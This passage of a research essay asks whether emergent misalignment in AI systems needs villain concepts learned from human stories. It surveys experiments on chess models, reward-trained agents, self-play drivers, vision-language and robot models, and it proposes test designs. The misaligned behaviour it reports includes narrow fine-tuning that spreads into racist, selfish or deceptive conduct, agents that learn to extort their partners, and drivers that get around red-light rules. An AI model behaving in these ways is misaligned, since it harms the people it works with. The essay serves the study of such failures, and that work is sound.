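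Separate beliefs also take much less storage. In the simplest case, with ten agents that have three possible states each, a joint belief takes 59,048 numbers and ten separate beliefs take 20. This difference strongly favours networks that represent the agents in their data as separate sources of behaviour, which they can do without training on text about anyone. But the automata in this experiment had temporary states rather than lasting traits, so it does not show that a network would form a concept of a particular kind of agent.

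### Weak and strong players in chess models

The clearest example of a variable for a kind of player comes from a chess model. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter network on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The network learned to predict the next character from the moves alone, written in standard notation, and was never given the players' Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength.

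Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on a network of the same design with random weights. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the moves themselves, but training the network added a good deal. To steer the network, he computed a skill vector, its average activations in strong players' games minus those in weak players' games. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations cut its win rate against the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess program, from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding the vector raised the rate only to 72.3%.

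Adding the skill vector helped much more when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves may have led the network to predict as if both players were weak. If so, its behavior roughly matches what the persona selection model describes in assistants, because the network inferred a weak player from bad moves and then kept playing like one. The positions were also unlike those in ordinary games, which could have lowered the win rate by itself, but that would not explain why the skill vector recovered so much of the loss.

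This network was given one game at a time, so it could learn only traits that show within a game. It could not learn whether people who play recklessly at chess also play recklessly at poker. This limit comes from the data, so a model trained on each person's record across many games would not have it.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, later studied what happens inside such a model when it plays badly. They used Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at 11 skill levels. Maia-2 receives the player's rating as an input rather than having to infer it. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. They used probes to check whether its activations still contained 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece.

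The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely varied between ratings. Maia-2 therefore represents the threat even when imitating a novice who overlooks it. At the lowest ratings, the model found the best move 14.4% of the time. This rose to 42.7% when Jiao and colleagues amplified the relevant autoencoder features, but only to 16.3% when they amplified random features. Maia-2 thus imitates weak players mostly by using the same knowledge differently.

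These chess models count against a strict reading of the fourth premise. A network can learn to imitate different kinds of people from recorded moves alone, without stories, and one internal direction can shift its play across a whole game. But humans made those moves, so the result doesn't show that a network could do the same without human data.

### Goals and partners in agents trained by reward

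Training an agent by reward does not directly reinforce accurate predictions. The agent has an incentive to represent what kind of partner it has only if doing so increases its reward, and an agent that works alone has no partner to represent.

An agent may not represent even a simple goal as a single concept that applies across situations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that navigates mazes containing a piece of cheese. Subtracting a "cheese vector" from the agent's activations made it ignore the cheese, but a vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A second vector, which drew the agent towards the top-right corner, often did transfer between mazes. Steering an agent in one situation is therefore weak evidence that it has a unified concept, and researchers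 need to test whether the same vector works in other situations.

Agents that deal with other agents have more to represent. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an observer network trained to predict how artificial agents would move around small grids. The observer compressed each agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers, which the researchers called a character embedding. It used this embedding to predict what an unfamiliar agent would do in a new grid, including which objects the agent would seek out. The embedding represents character in a thin sense, and the observer learned it entirely from movements. However, the researchers had designed a separate part of the network to hold it, and the observer never had to act.

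Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, showed that agents can learn something similar without a dedicated component. They trained an agent in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup, and rewarded it only for soup. Its partners differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. After training, probes could recover a partner's two speeds from the agent's memory, and the agent worked well with new partners. The speeds were much harder to recover from agents that could not assign jobs, which suggests they modelled their partners mainly when this was useful.

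Mon-Williams and colleagues chose each partner's serving speed and preparation speed independently, so a partner who was slow at serving was no more likely to be slow at preparing ingredients. An agent with a single variable for competence would still have had to track both speeds, so the experiment could not have produced such a variable for the reason given in the two-game example. The experiment shows that reward can lead an agent to represent other agents' traits, but leaves open whether reward can lead it to link those traits.

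Other tests of partner modelling require even less. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) checks whether an agent's prediction of the next moment in the kitchen includes the partner's next action. An agent could pass by predicting each step from the current scene, without forming a lasting estimate of what its partner is like.

Exploitation can also arise without stories. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and the rest against fixed strategies. A fixed strategy was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first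 round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents were not told who they were facing and had to work it out from the play.

The experiment separated the process into three steps. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during a game and adjust to it. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms and taking a larger share of the reward. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, their pressure on each other moved both towards cooperation.

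An agent that extorts its partner harms that partner in the game's terms, and nobody had shown these agents a story about extortion. But they played only one game, and their fixed opponents had no consistent character because Weis and colleagues drew all five probabilities at random. An opponent that betrayed a cooperative partner was no more likely than any other to take advantage of a partner who had just betrayed it. The agents could benefit from learning each opponent's habits, but the fixed strategies included no general type of exploiter for them to discover.

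### Careful and reckless drivers in one network

Modelling a reckless partner and acting recklessly are different abilities, and self-play in driving simulators can teach both. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without recordings of human drivers. One network controlled all the moving vehicles, but each driver had its own penalties for hitting other vehicles, leaving the road, crossing a red light and accelerating uncomfortably. The network received these penalties as inputs and learned to drive accordingly. Some drivers avoided collisions above all else, while others largely ignored them.

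A single set of weights could therefore produce many kinds of driver, depending on a few input numbers. Among systems that have seen no human behaviour, this is probably the closest counterpart to a language model's repertoire of personas. For the standard driving tests, the researchers set all the penalties to their maximum, which selected a cautious driver, but the same weights could still produce reckless ones.

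The reward settings did not encourage the network to form a concept of recklessness. Sisask and colleagues chose most of them independently, including those for collisions and red lights, so a driver with a low penalty for running red lights was no more likely to have a low penalty for collisions. The experiments with independent factors suggest that a network would keep these settings separate. Researchers could instead give each driver one recklessness score and use it to set all the driver's penalties. Comparing the resulting network with the original would show whether correlated traits are enough to produce a unified concept without human data.

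The drivers would also benefit from recognising recklessness in others, since they could not see one another's penalties. One version of the network had a memory and could in principle estimate another driver's recklessness over time. The transformer version received information only about the current moment, so it had to base any estimate on other drivers' positions and speeds.

Varying the rewards seems to matter more than adding more of the same practice. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving agents under fixed rewards for 100 billion steps and found that they still did not adapt well to traffic that behaved differently from them. The study contrasts them with GigaFlow, an earlier system that varied its drivers' rewards over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and learned to drive well among different kinds of traffic. A system trained mainly against copies of itself may therefore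 be a poor guide to what agents trained without stories can learn.

### How close this comes to a villain

Nothing found in the chess, prisoner's dilemma or simulated traffic systems is as broad as a villain concept, which connects tasks that have little in common. In GPT-4o, that concept would have to link Python code to medical advice and opinions about women. "Plays badly" applies to every chess position, but chess is a single task. The extorting agents played only the prisoner's dilemma, and nothing in the simulated traffic connected one kind of bad driving to another.

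This narrowness may only reflect how researchers trained them. A chess model can't connect chess with medicine because it has no data on medicine. The two-game example suggests that a network trained on the same players in hundreds of games would form broader variables, as long as the players behaved consistently. This is still a prediction, and other data may not work as well as text. Human text describes nearly every activity in the same vocabulary, which makes it easy to use one representation for all of them. Recordings of chess, driving and cooking have much less in common, so a network might learn a separate set of traits for each.

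Training environments also differ in whether harming others is distinct from playing well or badly. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a concept of harming the opponent would be hard to distinguish from a concept of skill. In Overcooked-AI, both cooks share the same reward, so a bad partner hurts itself as much as the other cook. Exploitation is distinct from both skill and incompetence only when agents can gain either by cooperating or by harming each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma and in traffic. These situations are the natural places to look for anything like malice.

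Even the simulated drivers may not represent harm to others as such. They lost reward for their own crashes, not for damage to the other vehicle. A defender of the dependence claim could fairly say that such a driver has a concept of its own losses but nothing resembling malice. Emergent misalignment, however, concerns behaviour. If narrow training made a driver ignore collisions everywhere, it would be broadly harmful even if nothing in its network represented other people's injuries.

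The defender has a stronger reply, which is that a language model uses the same machinery to predict a villain's words and to write the Assistant's replies. An Overcooked agent estimates its partner's speed but never has to act as a slow cook, so knowing about bad partners would not by itself give it bad behaviour for fine-tuning to bring out.

This reply works against most agents trained by reward, but not against the driving network or chess models that imitate many players, because both produce different kinds of behaviour from one set of weights. Bad training might also work by changing how an agent represents others. If fine-tuning taught an agent to treat one cooperative partner as easy to exploit, it might come to treat every partner that way. Its behaviour would then get worse in general, even if it had no representation of itself as bad.

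It is less clear whether models of video and sensor readings could have a comparable concept. A model trained on dashcam footage could learn that drivers who follow too closely also tend to jump red lights, but this would affect actions only if someone used the model's predictions to choose them. General video from the web would make a poor test because it includes films, which tell stories even without sound. Readings from industrial machines contain no stories. A model trained on them could use one variable for wear to help predict vibration, heat and leaks, and fine-tuning it on false vibration readings might then distort its other predictions. For these models, the argument from prediction is stronger than the direct evidence.

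### No decent character to restore

An agent that never learned the concept of a villain may also lack a decent character that further training could restore. About 120 examples of secure code re-aligned GPT-4o, probably by bringing back a helpful assistant character that the model could still play. An agent trained by self-play has no such character unless its training happened to produce one.

The behaviour self-play produces depends heavily on the reward. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that drivers trained by self-play with a simple reward for reaching their goals safely may drive aggressively, squeezing through narrow gaps. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to roughly 60 years of simulated experience produced drivers that waited for others to pass and coordinated markedly better with stand-ins for human drivers. The recordings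 contained no stories, so at least some considerate behaviour can come from a record of what people do, though waiting at a narrow gap is only a small part of being decent.

The drivers in Tartu learned a penalty without the rule behind it. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering a junction. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by their transformer in a separate driving simulator, and in about 16% of them the network had moved into the oncoming lane to go around the line. A person who did this would seem to have contempt for the law, but the network had never learned that there was a law. GigaFlow had very few such violations with what seems to have been a similar reward, so the behaviour is not inevitable.

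Cooperation can be similarly fragile. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues reliably learned to cooperate in the mixed group, where their partners put pressure on them to do so. Without that pressure, when the researchers told the agents who their opponent was or trained them only against another learning agent, both sides learned to defect.

Some writers expect the same problem in much more capable systems. *Foom & Doom 2* discusses a possible future AI that learns more as a brain does, and argues that its safety profile would be closer to that of MuZero, a reinforcement-learning program, than to that of language models. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that artificial superintelligence would differ systematically from today's language models and would be ruthless by default. Neither prediction follows from aggressive driving in a simulator, and the second goes far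 beyond what the experiments support. But the concern also applies to present-day agents. Anyone who tests a non-narrative agent for emergent misalignment must first show that it behaves well outside the narrow task, because otherwise the bad training has no good behaviour to spoil.

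## Tests of narrow fine-tuning beyond ordinary language models

No researchers seem to have published an experiment in which they taught a game-playing agent or robot, trained without any text, to harm others in one situation and then measured harm in unrelated ones. Such a test may exist under another name, especially in work on board games, audio or video. In the closest experiments, researchers either used systems trained on a lot of human text or taught a harmless change.

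### Racist replies about photographs

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. It is usually built on a language model trained on human writing, which contains plenty of villains. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,500 photographs of faces, each with a question and a racist reply. They then tested it on other subjects, using 250 questions about ordinary photographs and 150 prompts without pictures. Another model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers.

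The original model averaged 1.4 on the photograph questions. After fine-tuning, it averaged 70.7 on those questions and 41.2 on the text prompts. When the researchers trained a smaller set of added weights, it averaged 39.1 on the photograph questions and 1.2 on the text prompts. The misbehaviour therefore spread well beyond race. It was stronger when the test included a picture, as the training examples did, which fits the distance account.

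However, the scores don't distinguish harmful answers from incoherent ones. When Gulati and Raval steered the model away from misalignment at one layer, its score fell to 55.3, but stronger steering brought it back up to 69.1, they think because the answers became less coherent. They also mainly compare the fine-tuned model with the original, rather than with a copy trained on harmless replies to the same faces, so some of the rise may come from the fine-tuning itself. They report the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for the smaller set of weights and for a dataset with only 10% racist replies, so one of these figures may be a misprint.

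Although the title refers to agents, the model only answered questions. The experiment shows that emergent misalignment can start from pictures, but it can't show whether the effect needs human text, because the model contains a language model.

### Robots that start as language models

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. Developers make one by further training a vision-language model on recordings of robot movements until it outputs actions instead of words. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave two such models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary tasks in a simulated kitchen and varied the stated reason for doing them. One instruction was to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick.

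π0.5 performed about the same whether the reason was harmless or harmful, completing 97.1% of tasks with a harmless reason and between 95.4% and 96.6% with a harmful one. OpenVLA-OFT completed 19 of 20 tasks without a reason but failed all 560 runs with one, even when the reason was harmless, because it could not process the extra sentence.

Karne and Balaji also trained linear probes to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. In the language and vision-language models that the robot models were built from, a probe ranked a harmful instruction above a harmless one almost every time. When the harm was stated as a plain fact, the rate fell to 80% in OpenVLA-OFT and 83% in π0.5, where guessing would give 50%. It fell further when the instruction only implied the harm. The robot models may still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Simple word counts also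 did nearly as well as the original probes, so those probes may partly have detected vocabulary.

Nobody fine-tuned these robots on harmful examples, so the experiment does not test emergent misalignment, but it suggests that such a test would be hard to interpret. If training on dangerous demonstrations at the stove made a robot dangerous elsewhere, the cause could be a villain concept inherited from text. The dangerous behavior might also fail to spread because robot training had weakened that concept or disconnected it from the robot's actions.

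*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports that training on robot demonstrations progressively overwrites what the underlying vision-language model had learned. It proposes keeping the model's internal representations close to those of a frozen copy of the original. Researchers could train two robots on harmful demonstrations, one with this protection and one without it. If harmful behavior spread further beyond the demonstrated tasks in the protected robot, that would suggest that knowledge inherited from the original model contributes to emergent misalignment.

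### Image generators and forgotten safety training

Image generators are trained on captions rather than novels, which makes them interesting for this question, but the available evidence concerns a different problem, the forgetting of safety training. *SPQR* (2025) tests whether a generator's safety training survives harmless fine-tuning, such as adding an artistic style, and finds that many protections weaken substantially. A closer test would fine-tune a generator on violent pictures of one subject, count how many violent pictures it produces of other subjects, and compare the result with a copy trained on equally unusual but peaceful pictures.

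### A small model that never saw human text

The closest existing experiment is in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, where researchers trained a small network from scratch on sequences from an artificial world. Each input contains three to six "ideas", and each idea has its own small grammar, so it can appear as different strings of tokens. A label at the start indicates the task, which is to output certain ideas from the input. A domain determines which ideas appear and which tend to follow one another.

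Every task has two valid answers, which the researchers called aligned and misaligned. They pretrained the network on both, then used 3,000 further updates to teach it to give the aligned answer in every task and domain. Next, they used ten updates of 16 examples each to teach it the misaligned answer in a single task and domain. The table shows how much misaligned answers increased across all five domains.

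| Task | Aligned answer | Misaligned answer | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique or repeated (trained in one domain) | First idea that occurs once | First idea that occurs more than once | 84–93 |
| Most or least frequent | Most frequent idea | Least frequent idea | 59–78 |
| First or last | Last idea | First idea | 28–39 |
| Two other tasks based on position | For example, first and last ideas | For example, the middle idea | 11–21 |
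| Majority or minority | Idea that fills over half the input | First idea that is not the majority | About 0 |

The change spread to every domain, including one that shared almost nothing with the training domain. Almost all the answers were still valid, so the network had not simply broken down. In a larger version of the world, the change also spread to two domains whose ideas had never appeared in the network's training.

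The fine-tuning seems to have spread more than a habit of picking a particular position. When no idea is repeated, the misaligned answer in the trained task is the last idea. A network that had only learned to pick the last idea would have stayed aligned on the first-or-last task, where the last idea is the aligned answer. Instead, many answers on that task shifted toward the misaligned answer. Teaching the aligned answer on all the tasks at once may have created a shared variable for which kind of answer to give, and the final ten updates may have partly reversed it.

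However, the variable can't explain every result. The majority task barely changed, even though it has the same two answers as the first-or-last task when no idea has a majority.

Forgetting could also explain the misaligned answers, because 60% of the pretraining answers were misaligned, and losing the aligned training would bring some of them back. But results on the majority task did not change, which is evidence that forgetting is not the whole explanation. Training a copy of the model on an unrelated rule for the same number of updates would help measure how much forgetting contributed.

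A single direction in the network's activations also affected the behaviour. Adding it strongly to the aligned network cut the share of aligned answers from 96% to 23% across all tasks and domains. Subtracting it from the misaligned network raised the share only from 55% to 64%.

This experiment shows that a network with no concept of a person can generalise from a narrow fine-tune to other tasks, and that a single direction can produce the change. It doesn't refute the claim that emergent misalignment depends on character concepts, because neither answer harms anyone.

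### What a decisive test needs

The best design to adapt comes from a study of a language model. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a model to earn as much as possible in repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect. It also became more selfish in the Dictator Game, where one player alone decides how to divide a sum, and on measures of narcissism and of how much it valued other people's outcomes. The Dictator Game can also be used to test an agent trained without text, which couldn't fill in a questionnaire.

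The agent should first behave well in several unrelated situations that differ in both task and setting. In the study that used the artificial world, language models trained on bad medical advice often gave bad financial advice too, but misbehaviour spread less from giving advice to summarising or criticising a text. Stacking boxes in three different warehouses would therefore count as only one situation for a robot. *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly proposes separating levels of generalisation when judging whether misalignment is emergent.

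Researchers should define harm before training begins, in terms of what happens to others. This is easier in a game than in conversation, because the program can record each player's losses. Language models that grade answers are less exact. Li and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.60 between their grader's scores and human ratings of 200 answers. Losses alone are not enough, however, because an agent that has forgotten how to play can also hurt its partner. Each test of harm therefore needs a second version that requires the same skill but gives the agent a good reason to help.

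The harmful training must be confined to one situation, and a copy of the agent should receive harmless training that matches it as closely as possible. The class dataset in *Emergent Misalignment* is a good example because its replies were identical to those in the insecure-code dataset. Even small differences between the two kinds of training can make the results misleading, as unequal answer lengths did in *An Emergent Mirage*.

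Finally, the test should check for the kind of forgetting that Zhang and colleagues describe in language models. An agent that was selfish before it learned to cooperate could become selfish again after any further training. Researchers should compare the fine-tuned agent with a copy saved before it learned to cooperate, to check whether it is merely returning to its old behaviour.

### An example with four settings

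A two-player game with four settings could meet these conditions. In an orchard, each player has a store of fruit and can take fruit from the other. At a fork in the road, one player sees which path is flooded and signals to the other, who has to choose a path. In a workshop, either player can jam the other's machine at a small loss to itself. In a clearing, one player finds more food than it can use and can leave some for the other.

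The players would learn by self-play, with no text and no recordings of people. As in the simulated traffic of Tartu, each player would receive a list of its own penalties as input, but here the penalties would be for harming its partner. The penalties for taking fruit and for sending false signals would always rise and fall together, while those for jamming machines and for hoarding food would vary independently. Before going on, the researchers would confirm that the agent is considerate in all four settings when every penalty is at its maximum.

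They would then reward the agent for taking its partner's fruit, but only in the orchard, while its inputs still listed the maximum penalties. The control agent would earn the same reward for the same moves, but its partner's store would refill at once, so the partner would lose nothing.

They could also train a version to imitate recordings of another agent taking fruit. An agent trained by reward has to take some fruit on its own before the reward can strengthen the behaviour, so its starting habits may matter more. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for differences between their reward-trained language models.

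Invented results show how to read such a test:

| Behaviour | Before | After harmless training | After harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a false signal | 3% | 5% | 30% |
| Sends a false signal when both players need a true one | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Jams the partner's machine | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Hoards food it cannot use | 8% | 21% | 23% |

The effect of the harmful training is the difference between the last two columns. False signals rose 25 points more than in the control, and the second row shows that the agent could still signal correctly. Hoarding also rose sharply, but it rose almost as much after harmless training. This agent would have become deceptive outside the orchard without becoming broadly harmful.

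The settings also make it possible to tell the rival accounts apart, because the behaviour linked to taking fruit occurs in a setting that looks quite different from the orchard, while the clearing looks like the orchard but has an independent penalty.

| Account | False signals (linked, looks different) | Hoarding (independent, looks similar) | Jamming (independent, looks different) |
|---|---|---|---|
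| Character concept learned from stories | No increase | No increase | No increase |
| Trait correlation | Large increase | Little or none | Little or none |
| Efficiency | Increase if signals share a strong variable with taking | Same condition | Same condition |
| Distance | Small increase | Large increase | Small increase |

Researchers can't draw a firm prediction from the efficiency account until they look inside the network. Before the harmful training, they could find a direction that makes the original agent take fruit and check which other behaviours it changes. If the broad solution is easier to learn here too, as Soligo et al. found in language models, training the agent to take fruit without sending false signals should take extra effort.

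Similarity to the orchard is partly a matter of judgement, so the researchers should measure it from the original agent's activations. They could also train a second agent in which the penalty for taking fruit rises and falls with the penalty for jamming, rather than with the penalty for false signals. If the link matters, this agent should show the increase in jamming instead of false signals, even though the settings look the same. A third agent, with all four penalties linked, would test whether the harm can become broad.

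A defender of the dependence claim could object that linking the penalties builds a villain by hand. In a sense it does, but the agent would still have learned this villain without stories, and the fourth premise holds that only a character learned from stories could produce emergent misalignment. The objection works better as a doubt about how often this would happen by accident. Most developers wouldn't link the penalties deliberately, and an agent trained by ordinary self-play might never learn that players who take fruit also lie.

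A failure of the harmful behaviour to spread would be more informative if the researchers also trained a language model on the same game. If the language model's harmful behaviour spread beyond the orchard over many training runs and the other agent's did not, that would give some support to the claim that emergent misalignment depends on character concepts learned from human stories. The comparison would be rough, because the language model would also differ in size and general ability.

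### Language models with and without stories

The complementary test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical language models, one with narrative data and one without, then give both the same narrow fine-tuning and the same harmless control fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues filtered discussion of AI, not stories, out of the pretraining data.

If emergent misalignment depends on characters from stories, it should largely disappear in the model trained without narrative data. The trait-correlation account predicts a weaker effect only to the extent that the missing text had linked different kinds of bad conduct. Under the efficiency account, the effect should persist if the remaining text still gives medical and financial advice a strong shared signal. Under the distance account, it should persist if that text still places the two kinds of advice close together.

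The main problem is that removing stories also removes much of what a model knows about people, including what they want, what hurts them and when they intend harm. A model trained without stories might learn to recommend dangerous doses but still give sensible financial advice. That could be because it lacks the concept of a villain, or because it doesn't know enough about people to see what bad medical and financial advice have in common.

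Two more models would help separate these explanations. Researchers could collect text that describes people without showing anyone act or speak, such as tables of survey results, legal definitions of intent and lists of symptoms of personality disorders. They would include this text in the pretraining data of one model trained on stories and one trained without them, and leave it out of the other two. If misalignment spread in the model trained on this text but no stories, stories would not be necessary, although a concept of a bad person might be. If it spread only in the models trained on stories, that would be much stronger evidence for the dependence claim than any experiment has provided.

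Even then, the models would need to know roughly the same amount about people. Researchers could test this by asking each model which traits tend to occur together and which acts injure someone. A novel may teach more of this per page than a survey table does, so a model trained without stories might need far more text to reach the same score. If researchers matched the models only by word count, stories could seem necessary for emergent misalignment even if they only helped the models learn about people faster.
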